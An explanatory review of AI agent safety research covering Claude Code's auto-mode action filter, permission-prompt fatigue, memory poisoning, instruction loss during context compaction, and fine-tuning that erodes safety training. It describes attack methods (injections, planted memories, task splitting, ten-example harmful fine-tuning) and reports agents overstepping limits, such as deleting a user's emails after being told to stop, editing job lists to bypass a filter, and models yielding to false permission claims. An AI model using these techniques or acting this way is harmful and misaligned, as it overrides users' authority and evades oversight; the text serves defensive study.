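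The system first runs a quick yes-or-no check, tuned to block when in doubt. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, this check raised false alarms on 8.5% of the harmless ones. The same model then reasons at length about the flagged calls, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

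If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of the blocks would be correct. These false alarms would matter less than those in the email example, because a mistaken block usually requires only one retry.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the filter's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

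Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests where it was hard to judge what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

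Part of the reason is that auto mode doesn't send file edits inside the project folder to the filter. When the usual command for deleting stored files or cancelling jobs was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed them instead. Ji and colleagues had put those lists inside the project folder, which probably made this route easier to find than usual. But on the 160 actions that the filter did judge, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The filter doesn't see tool results, which probably contributed to these errors, since the results would have shown who owned each job.

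The share of tasks completed safely was 29.7% without auto mode and only 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128. As Ji and colleagues note, their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. Their result is still a reason for caution when an agent handles vague requests on shared systems.

Anthropic has since given the filter more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In August 2026, Anthropic reported tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The filter missed 12% of the attacks before the changes and 7% after. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, and in that set the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed.

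| Test of auto mode's action filter | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's authority | 17% | – |
| Invented data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the filter judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The announcement also reports an evaluation by the testing company Trajectory Labs, in which none of the 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. This result is weak evidence that the filter works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The average attack success rate without auto mode was 0.09%, which corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model. Later in August, the security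 researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode on Claude Opus 5, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. One attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs per attack are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the earlier zero success rate depended on the attacks chosen.

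### Approval fatigue

The older alternative to an action filter is to ask the user for permission. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

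A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

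The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people protecting their own work might do better. Some of the decline could also come from testers who clicked through quickly, since they would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful readers. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large. Testers caught only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 commands, 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

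Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A grading model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Constant permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. A developer who wants useful human review should probably ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

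### Authority and provenance

Judging an action seems to require information that judging a text does not, and Li and Zhao (2026) build a general argument on this difference in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asked for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from examples. But the tool call that deletes an account is the same whether the deletion is what the user wants or a disaster.

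Whether an action is harmful depends on its authority and its provenance. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted, the action exceeds what the user granted when auth(a) isn't contained in A. Provenance here means whether the user or an outsider caused the action. Neither A nor provenance appears in the text of the action.

In Li and Zhao's main example, an agent with a tool for deleting accounts reads a document that describes deleting a particular user as a product test. The original model refuses, but a model trained to resist injection deletes the account. Li and Zhao report that the trained model complies in 78% of such attacks because the request contains none of the words it was trained to treat as signs of an attack.

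They propose judging an agent's action by three properties:

- Competence means that the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint means that it uses no more authority than the user granted.
- Resistance means that no adversary's instruction controls it.

An action is aligned if it has all three. Most safety tests record only whether the model refused a malicious request and complied with a harmless one. Li and Zhao are right that such a score can't measure restraint. An email assistant that deletes three drafts with a tool limited to one folder gets the same score as one that uses a tool with access to the whole account. They cite a study in which models without any defence training used the least authority needed in fewer than 15% of requests. The broader tools were often easier to call because they didn't require some details, such as a folder name.

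They conclude from this that safety training can make an agent less safe, and that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to act safely, because the information it needs is missing from its input. They want software outside the model to compare each action with the permissions the user granted, and they suggest that developers could then drop the trained defences.

The argument that training can't work is incomplete. The action's text doesn't include authority or provenance, but the model also reads the user's request and the developer's rules, and the software marks which text came from a tool. A developer can also state in the context what the assistant is authorized to do, for example that it may delete drafts in the invoices folder and nothing else. The external check that Li and Zhao recommend needs the same statement, and whoever writes it for the check can usually give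 it to the model too.

Auto mode shows that a trained model can use this information. When Anthropic removed the user's messages from the filter's input, the filter missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so it had evidently been using the messages to judge what users had authorised. Models have also become much better at resisting injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, only 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. This improvement would be hard to explain if models could learn nothing about provenance.

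The account-deletion example from *The Autonomy Tax* doesn't establish the general claim either. The deceptive request came from the user, and injection training teaches a model to follow the user. The example shows that training can backfire, but not that it always does, since Meta SecAlign did almost no damage to ordinary tasks in the same study.

The rest of the argument is a strong case against relying on training alone. Hong and colleagues gave agents explicit rules in the prompt on a customer-service benchmark and found that GPT-4o broke them in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. GPT-5 made much better use of the same information, but a company couldn't accept a 20% failure rate for refunds or medical records. A program that checks the agent's permissions can enforce them throughout a task.

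Dropping the trained defences would still be a mistake. An external check can confirm that the assistant may write to the accountant, but it can't detect whether an injected instruction determined what was attached. Preventing that depends largely on the model's resistance to injection. Li and Zhao also list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an open problem. Where nobody can define permissions precisely, the model has to use its judgement in cases the rules don't cover.

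### Claims of permission

Telling the model in its context that permission was granted helps only if that is true. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs that criminals and other users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left behind. Its August 2026 report found that safeguards gave little protection. Most people used no sophisticated technique. They often just said that they had permission or owned the equipment, and the model went ahead.

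One operator wanted to send mass email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages, and called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to the service's former users. The model reversed its assessment because of that one sentence, and invented an innocent explanation for why the address lists were named after other companies. In another case, a model became suspicious of someone building a tool to flood websites with traffic and kept objecting, but it had already written the basic tool.

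Talos gives no success rates, and its logs come from people who had already chosen to use AI for such work, so they don't show how often a false claim succeeds. These people were also the users, which makes their cases misuse rather than injection. But agents have the same difficulty verifying claims. The email assistant can read that a message comes from the user's manager, and that the manager has approved a payment, but it can't check either claim. More training could make a model ask for proof, but it can't give the model a way to know whether a particular claim is true. Software can sometimes check by looking up who owns a server or whether an approval is on record.

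### Harmful sequences of harmless steps

Talos also found people splitting harmful projects into parts so small that no individual request appeared harmful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. One group built an attack platform that described tasks to its agents in neutral words that hid their purpose, and the agents carried them out.

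The same thing can happen within one agent's work. An email assistant might copy a contract into a folder and later share that folder with a supplier who needs another file in it. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so a filter that judges each tool call separately would allow both, and the supplier would get the contract.

Auto mode's filter can catch some of these sequences because it reads the session's earlier tool calls as well as the current one. Anthropic instructs it to treat a chain of commands as one action and to judge what a program does when the agent writes and then runs it. When an agent hands part of a task to another agent, the filter checks the assignment first and reviews the second agent's actions at the end. The first check is necessary because the first agent's instructions look like a request from the user to the second agent.

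A shield handles sequences more rigorously, since temporal logic can express rules about past actions. A developer could require that once the assistant has opened a contract, it never sends or shares anything outside the company. The shield then has to track only whether the assistant has opened one. But this rule would also block many legitimate emails, and the developer has to think of each dangerous combination in advance.

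Harmful work spread over several sessions is harder to catch, because a filter that reads one session's transcript doesn't check the others, but permissions can persist between sessions. One credential thief in Talos's logs kept a file of 121 pre-approved command patterns, which let the agent work with few interruptions. Others saved blanket authorisations in the agent's memory, which it would read again in later sessions.

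## Poisoned and lost memories in AI agents

Both users and outsiders can plant notes in an agent's memory, and an agent can also lose instructions without being attacked. Researchers have recently measured how often each happens and how well various defences work.

### From an email to a memory

Suppose a stranger writes to the email assistant's user and claims that the accountant has a new address. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for such a claim to enter an agent's long-term memory:

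- Someone explicitly tells the agent to remember it.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides that the claim qualifies.
- The conversation outgrows the context, and a model replaces the older part with a summary. Developers call this compaction.
- The agent finishes a task and writes down the steps as a procedure to reuse.

In the last three cases, the model decides what to keep while reading a context that mixes the user's words with other people's. Dash and colleagues found that the instructions for this decision are often vague, and that the software typically stores the result without checking it or reliably recording its source.

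Some memory systems keep whole messages, while others have a model extract short facts or link related notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT puts all saved memories in the context. Other systems search for entries similar in meaning to the user's request by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. An attacker who can guess what the user will ask can therefore make a false entry more likely to be retrieved. A false document in a collection that the agent searches can have the same effect as a false memory entry.

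Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its memory into the system prompt when a session begins. A stranger's claim would enter Hermes as a tool result, which has the lowest rank in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. Once saved to memory, the claim would return as part of the system prompt, which has the highest rank, and a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would then trust it.

### Why training and filters miss planted entries

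Developers could instead put retrieved memories in a slot for untrusted data, like the one StruQ and SecAlign use. The model would then be less likely to act on a planted instruction. But it would also tend to ignore the user's own saved preferences, since many of those are instructions too.

A text filter can inspect an entry before the agent saves it, but a poisoned entry may look harmless. For example, it may announce a new address, as many honest emails do. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tried two injection detectors on texts designed to poison an assistant's memory. One detector caught none of them. The other, a ChatGPT model prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the texts worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. Dash and colleagues found a smaller gap. The best of their four detectors caught 84% of attacks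 with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, and 43% of attacks without them. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped little.

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) points out that an outside check on a tool call, such as an action filter, has access to the call but not to the poisoned text that led to it. If a user asks the assistant to send an invoice to the accountant, and the assistant uses a poisoned address from its memory, the action appears to match the request. The email that supplied the address may have arrived months earlier. A filter could catch the mistake by comparing the address with a contact list that the assistant can't edit.

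### Experiments on planted memories

Early experiments gave the attacker a lot of access. AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store, and MINJA (2025) assumed the attacker could talk to the agent. Both showed that planted entries can change what an agent does later. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) demonstrated attacks on agents that handle cryptocurrency, including some built with the popular ElizaOS library. Nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction, so one false memory could cause a permanent loss.

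A personal assistant normally talks only to its user, so an attacker has to reach it through what it reads. Torres and colleagues limited their attacker to sending emails and calendar invitations. They tested five memory systems with four models, starting each agent with memories of a simulated working week. Across 16 scenarios, the agents stored about 98% of the planted texts, which mostly shows that they saved nearly everything they read. More worryingly, the planted entry changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time when the user later made a relevant request. Each attack was designed for a particular kind of request, so the rate over a user's ordinary requests would be lower.

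The design of the memory system also makes a large difference. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, the open-source OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted instructions and Hermes stored 67%. Once stored, an instruction influenced a related later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory automatically, while OpenClaw retrieves an entry only when the model calls a search tool.

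Pulipaka and colleagues ran the strongest test on models from 2026. They used an automated search to find a reusable attack that could plant many different false memories, then combined it with ordinary documents such as news articles and legal filings. Some of the false memories were meant to change the assistant's answers, and others its actions. In a separate test, they placed false memories in a memory store and gave the agent new tasks. The table's last column gives the share of related agent tasks in which the model acted on a false memory after the software had retrieved it.

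| Model | Stored, aimed at answers | Stored, aimed at actions | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The success rate for the whole chain of storing, retrieving and acting on a false memory ranged from 3% to 66% across models on related agent tasks. The 3% must belong to Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it stored the fewest of these memories. Sonnet often explicitly refused to save them, yet it acted on 60% of those that researchers later put in its context. This is good evidence that a trained safeguard can work while the model can see that a claim comes from a document, and weaken once that information is gone. Newer models resist injection much better, but this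 probably helps them refuse to store false memories more than it helps them ignore ones already stored.

The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so this shows that the problem exists in real products but doesn't give a general success rate.

The whole chain succeeded at most 5% of the time on unrelated tasks. A false memory about invoices rarely affects a question about travel, partly because the software rarely retrieves it.

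### A small chance in every session

Suppose a planted entry takes effect in only 1% of sessions, and that sessions are independent. The chance that it takes effect at least once in 100 sessions is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The chance passes 50% after 69 sessions. The same formula applies to repeated injection attempts, but there the attacker has to send something each time. With a planted memory, the user provides the attempts by continuing to use the assistant.

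In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and five memory systems. They filled the agent's memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, planted one text during the first task, and then let the agent carry on with office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With one of the memory systems, Memora, the text took effect in 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs. With the other four, it took effect in 0% to 31% of runs.

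A run had about 21 later tasks on average. At a success rate of 5.3% per task, the formula gives a 68% chance of at least one success. The measured 45% is lower partly because the successes clustered in some runs, much as successful injections clustered in a few scenarios in Anthropic's tests. Similarly, if 1% is an average over users with different risks, fewer than 63% of them will be affected within 100 sessions.

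In tests without the earlier conversations, the planted text took effect less often in later tasks in four of the five systems. In Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the context, the rate stayed at about 15%. In tests with the earlier conversations, no attack on Letta succeeded. All five systems were less vulnerable when their memory held a lot of ordinary material, probably because the planted text had to compete with it. A new assistant with an almost empty memory may therefore be easier to poison.

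### Companies that plant recommendations

People have already tried memory poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in links emailed over 60 days. Many websites offer a button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request to summarise the page. In these cases, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. All 31 were real businesses, including some that offered health or financial advice and one that sold security products.

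The assistant receives this request as the user's own message, because the user clicked the button. Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages and emails therefore doesn't directly help.

Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its findings are strong evidence that companies want to influence assistants' memories, but weak evidence of how often they succeed. Dash and colleagues also mention a 2025 case in Google's Gemini, reported by Rehberger, the researcher who later bypassed auto mode.

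### Instructions lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. The agent started deleting emails anyway and carried on when she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. In a post that Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that the request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

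Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted Yue's "entire inbox", while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue's screenshots show the agent setting out to delete everything before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. The compaction explanation also rests on Yue's own account. It could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

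In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave a similar inbox task and the same kind of instruction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

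The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in only 2 of 25 sessions. Repeating the instruction right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had already described the task as deleting emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

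In a wider set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints that Wang and colleagues had inserted. In one set of conversations, about 90% of constraints survived when the software summarised after 10,000 tokens, but far fewer survived when it summarised after 100,000.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same problem in models from seven developers. None of the models broke a rule that was still in the full context, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of episodes. The rate was 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and zero when it had kept it. Chen used very short summaries, which made the problem worse. In a separate test, 88% of rules survived in summaries limited to 300 words, but only 23% survived in summaries limited to 15.

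The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes after reading its own summaries, but in 53% after reading summaries by DeepSeek's model. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, but the difference is large. A developer who tests only the model that takes the actions could miss the cause of the violations.

Violations of company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data. A summary can drop a company's own rules because they often exist only in the context, but it can't remove a trained refusal, which is stored in the model's weights.

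Ordinary performance tests may not reveal this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of models with very long contexts. But in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover the state of its work by rereading the project's files, but the user's instructions may have existed only in the original conversation.

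An attacker can also cause this loss on purpose. Chen planted text in tool results that led the summarising model to leave out a rule. A fixed version of the attack never worked on one model, but an optimised version made that model break rules 65% of the time. A filter that checks memory for false or harmful entries could miss this attack, because the resulting summary may contain nothing false.

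### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a warning in the system prompt not to save memories on the instructions of outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find a wording that reduced the share of answer-changing memories GPT-5.5 stored from 99.8% to 1.2%. The models still saved memories normally when users asked them to. But under an attack adapted to the warning, GPT-5.5 stored 15.2%, and Kimi K2.6 went from 6.2% to 64.6%. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a strict reminder kept both models below 5%, even under the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored 67.4%.

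Software can also restrict what the agent writes to memory. In the strictest policy Torres and colleagues tested, a judge model scores each proposed entry on seven points, including who sent it and whether it could redirect messages. A fixed formula can then reject the entry, and a second judge looks for signs that an attacker has misled the first. With three of the four models as judges, the policy let through an average of 15% of the planted entries. With Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, it let through 77%.

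Adding another check at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three better judges and to 20% for Llama. In the memory system that Torres and colleagues describe in most detail, the strict policy or the retrieval check lowered the score for correct answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models. That drop is small, but the attackers in this test didn't know about the defence.

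Checking memory entries one at a time is less useful if an attacker splits a false claim across several. One email might mention that the accountant uses two addresses, another that the newer one is for invoices, and a third might give the newer address. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared such split entries with single false entries and with dormant ones, which do nothing until a particular task comes up. They tested ten models on 1,227 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which the planted content changed the model's answer as intended, and the share of correct answers without an attack.

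| Defence | Single entry | Split entries | Dormant entry | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Weighting by source at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Judge model before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

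Gao and colleagues conclude that checks run before an entry is saved have a structural blind spot for both split and dormant entries. Their results support this better for split entries than for dormant ones, since each piece of a split entry may be harmless by itself. The judge model reduced the success of dormant entries by about 75%, roughly as much as for single entries. This makes sense because an instruction to copy every monthly report to an outside address looks suspicious long before the end of the month.

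Provenance labels, which record where each entry came from, would let the software treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's instruction. In Gao and colleagues' test, weighting by source helped mainly with split entries. A label also has to remain valid when its entry is rewritten. If a summary merges the user's words with a stranger's email, a single label can't describe both.

Planted content can also spread to entries the agent writes itself. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, which then looks like a precedent. In one of Yang and colleagues' memory systems, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these newer entries. To carry the stranger's label over to each of them, the software would have to track data through every step of the agent's work.

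Deleting the original poisoned entry may therefore not be enough, which is a reason to use rollback. The software saves copies of the memory at intervals and, after an attack, restores one from before the attack, which also removes newer entries. The user loses any useful notes saved since that copy, and rollback can't undo a sent email. Somebody also has to notice the attack, which could take months if the poisoned entry affects only 1% of sessions.

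SafeHarness combines rollback with provenance labels, tool permissions and checks on actions. Lin and colleagues report that it reduced attack success by about 42% on average compared with no protection. That figure covers several kinds of attack and all the defences together, so it gives little indication of how well the labels or the rollback protect memory.

Expiry limits how many sessions an entry can affect. In the 1% example, deleting every entry after 30 sessions would lower the chance of harm over 100 sessions from 63% to 26%. But it would also delete real preferences, which the user would have to repeat. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a less drastic system that lets unused entries fade and strengthens useful ones. However, the system might well count a planted entry as useful if it keeps coming up in the agent's work. The system's roughly 2,200 software tests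 check that its parts work as designed, not that they resist an attacker.

Microsoft recommends that people review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This should catch a memory that praises an unfamiliar company, but probably not one that gives a plausible new address for their accountant. Asking users to approve every memory before the agent saves it would likely cause the same fatigue as constant permission prompts.

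The best defence against lost instructions is to keep the rules out of the text that a model summarises. Chen found that summarisation caused no extra violations when a rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. When Chen had the software copy other rules back into the context after each summary, violations fell to 0% in the main tests, although Chen reports that the method still fails in some harder cases. The rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of the context at the sizes common in real products.

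This approach requires the software to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract constraints from the conversation and add them back after the summary, which kept more than 90% of them. The extraction step also has to check who stated each rule. If it accepts rules from emails, an attacker could plant one that every later summary preserves.

Software can enforce some rules without keeping them in the agent's context. If the software had blocked each deletion until Yue approved it, her agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after losing her instruction.

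## How later training weakens earlier safety training

Suppose the company that runs the email assistant trains its model further on thousands of its own past emails so that the replies match the house style. The emails contain polite answers to ordinary requests and hardly any refusals. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the same weights that hold the model's safeguards, so it can weaken those safeguards even if nobody intends it to. People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards on purpose, which takes far less data and is much harder to prevent.

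### Why a new goal can erase an old behaviour

Fine-tuning usually adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. The loss L falls as the desired answers become more probable. If the examples include no harmful requests, L stays the same whether the model refuses such requests or not. RLHF at least penalises moving away from the earlier model, although only on the training prompts. This loss has no such penalty.

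The loss doesn't reward the model for dropping its refusals either, so any damage has to come through shared weights. Let z(θ) be the log-odds that the model refuses some harmful request. One small training step of size η changes z by about

−η · (∇z · ∇L)

Here ∇z and ∇L list how quickly z and L change with each weight, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If refusals and email style depended on separate weights, the sum would be zero. In practice, a step that makes "Sure, here is the invoice" more likely probably also makes "Sure" a little more likely after a harmful request. A thousand steps that each lowered z by 0.005 would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about 150. Training can also raise z if the new examples are cautious.

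This fits a finding by He and colleagues (2024), which *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts. Fine-tuning on harmless examples degraded safety when those examples affected the model in a similar way to harmful data.

Researchers disagree about why so little further training is enough to weaken safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposals besides the dependence of refusals on an answer's first few words. One is that safety training affects only a sparse set of weights. Another, called elasticity, is that a model quickly reverts toward its pretrained behavior when trained further, because pretraining used far more data than safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions drifted.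 The paper concludes that general forgetting can't fully explain the loss. However, this fine-tuning was meant to damage safety training, and ordinary data may have a different effect.

### Ten harmful examples, or a public dataset

The best-known measurements come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

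Two of the experiments simulate an attacker. One used training data that openly paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other used ten examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged obedience. The remaining experiments simulate a well-meaning developer who uses Alpaca or Dolly, two popular public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
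|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The attack with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took only five weight updates on Llama. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, used in both training and testing. Each before-and-after comparison is therefore fair, but small differences between rows mean little.

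The Alpaca result matters most for ordinary companies because nobody had designed the data to do harm. After one pass through it, the number of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful rose from about 18 to about 105. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories, so a developer who tested only a few kinds of request could miss the damage. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which suggests that careless settings add to the risk.

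These rates are for 2023 models and the checks that OpenAI ran at the time. OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, but GPT-4, prompted as a judge, gave all of them the top harm score, so a better screen was already possible. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing. However, the GPT-4 judge flagged none of the obedience examples, and by 2024 other researchers had found ways to disguise harmful training data so that each example looked innocent. Screening can't do much when training weakens safety by accident, because a dataset like Alpaca contains nothing to flag.

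Newer open models still have this weakness, as shown by the ten examples that damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety training. Comparable rates for the commercial models of 2026 are hard to find, so it isn't safe to assume that $0.20 of fine-tuning would still have the same effect.

All these tests measured refusals. For an email assistant, resistance to prompt injection may matter more, and fine-tuning on a company's own emails could directly weaken it. If colleagues wrote "please send me the contract" and the recorded reply attached the contract, training on those exchanges teaches the model to follow requests in emails.

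### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding exchanges in which the answer included an unrequested security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers had selected the questions, so 20% isn't the rate for everyday conversation.

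In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant in the examples harming a user who trusted it.

A model with emergent misalignment also differs from a jailbroken model because it can still refuse direct harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out. A developer who reran the 330 instructions after fine-tuning might find the refusals intact and release a misaligned model.

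A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many personas, and that narrow bad examples make a harmful persona more likely in every context. This resembles the mixture in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, with fine-tuning raising the weight α of the ill-behaved component. The explanation also accounts for the security-class control. A helpful teacher would also write flawed code for a lesson, so those examples are not evidence of a malicious persona.

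Developers can use the same logic as a precaution called inoculation prompting. During training they add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so the model has less to learn from examples of it. They remove the prompt afterwards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation as a partial fix that can still generalise badly.

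Later studies suggest that the effect extends beyond training on code. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations also produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two vectors, was enough. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, those vectors contain 8,192 numbers, which determine the changes to all 16.8 million weights.

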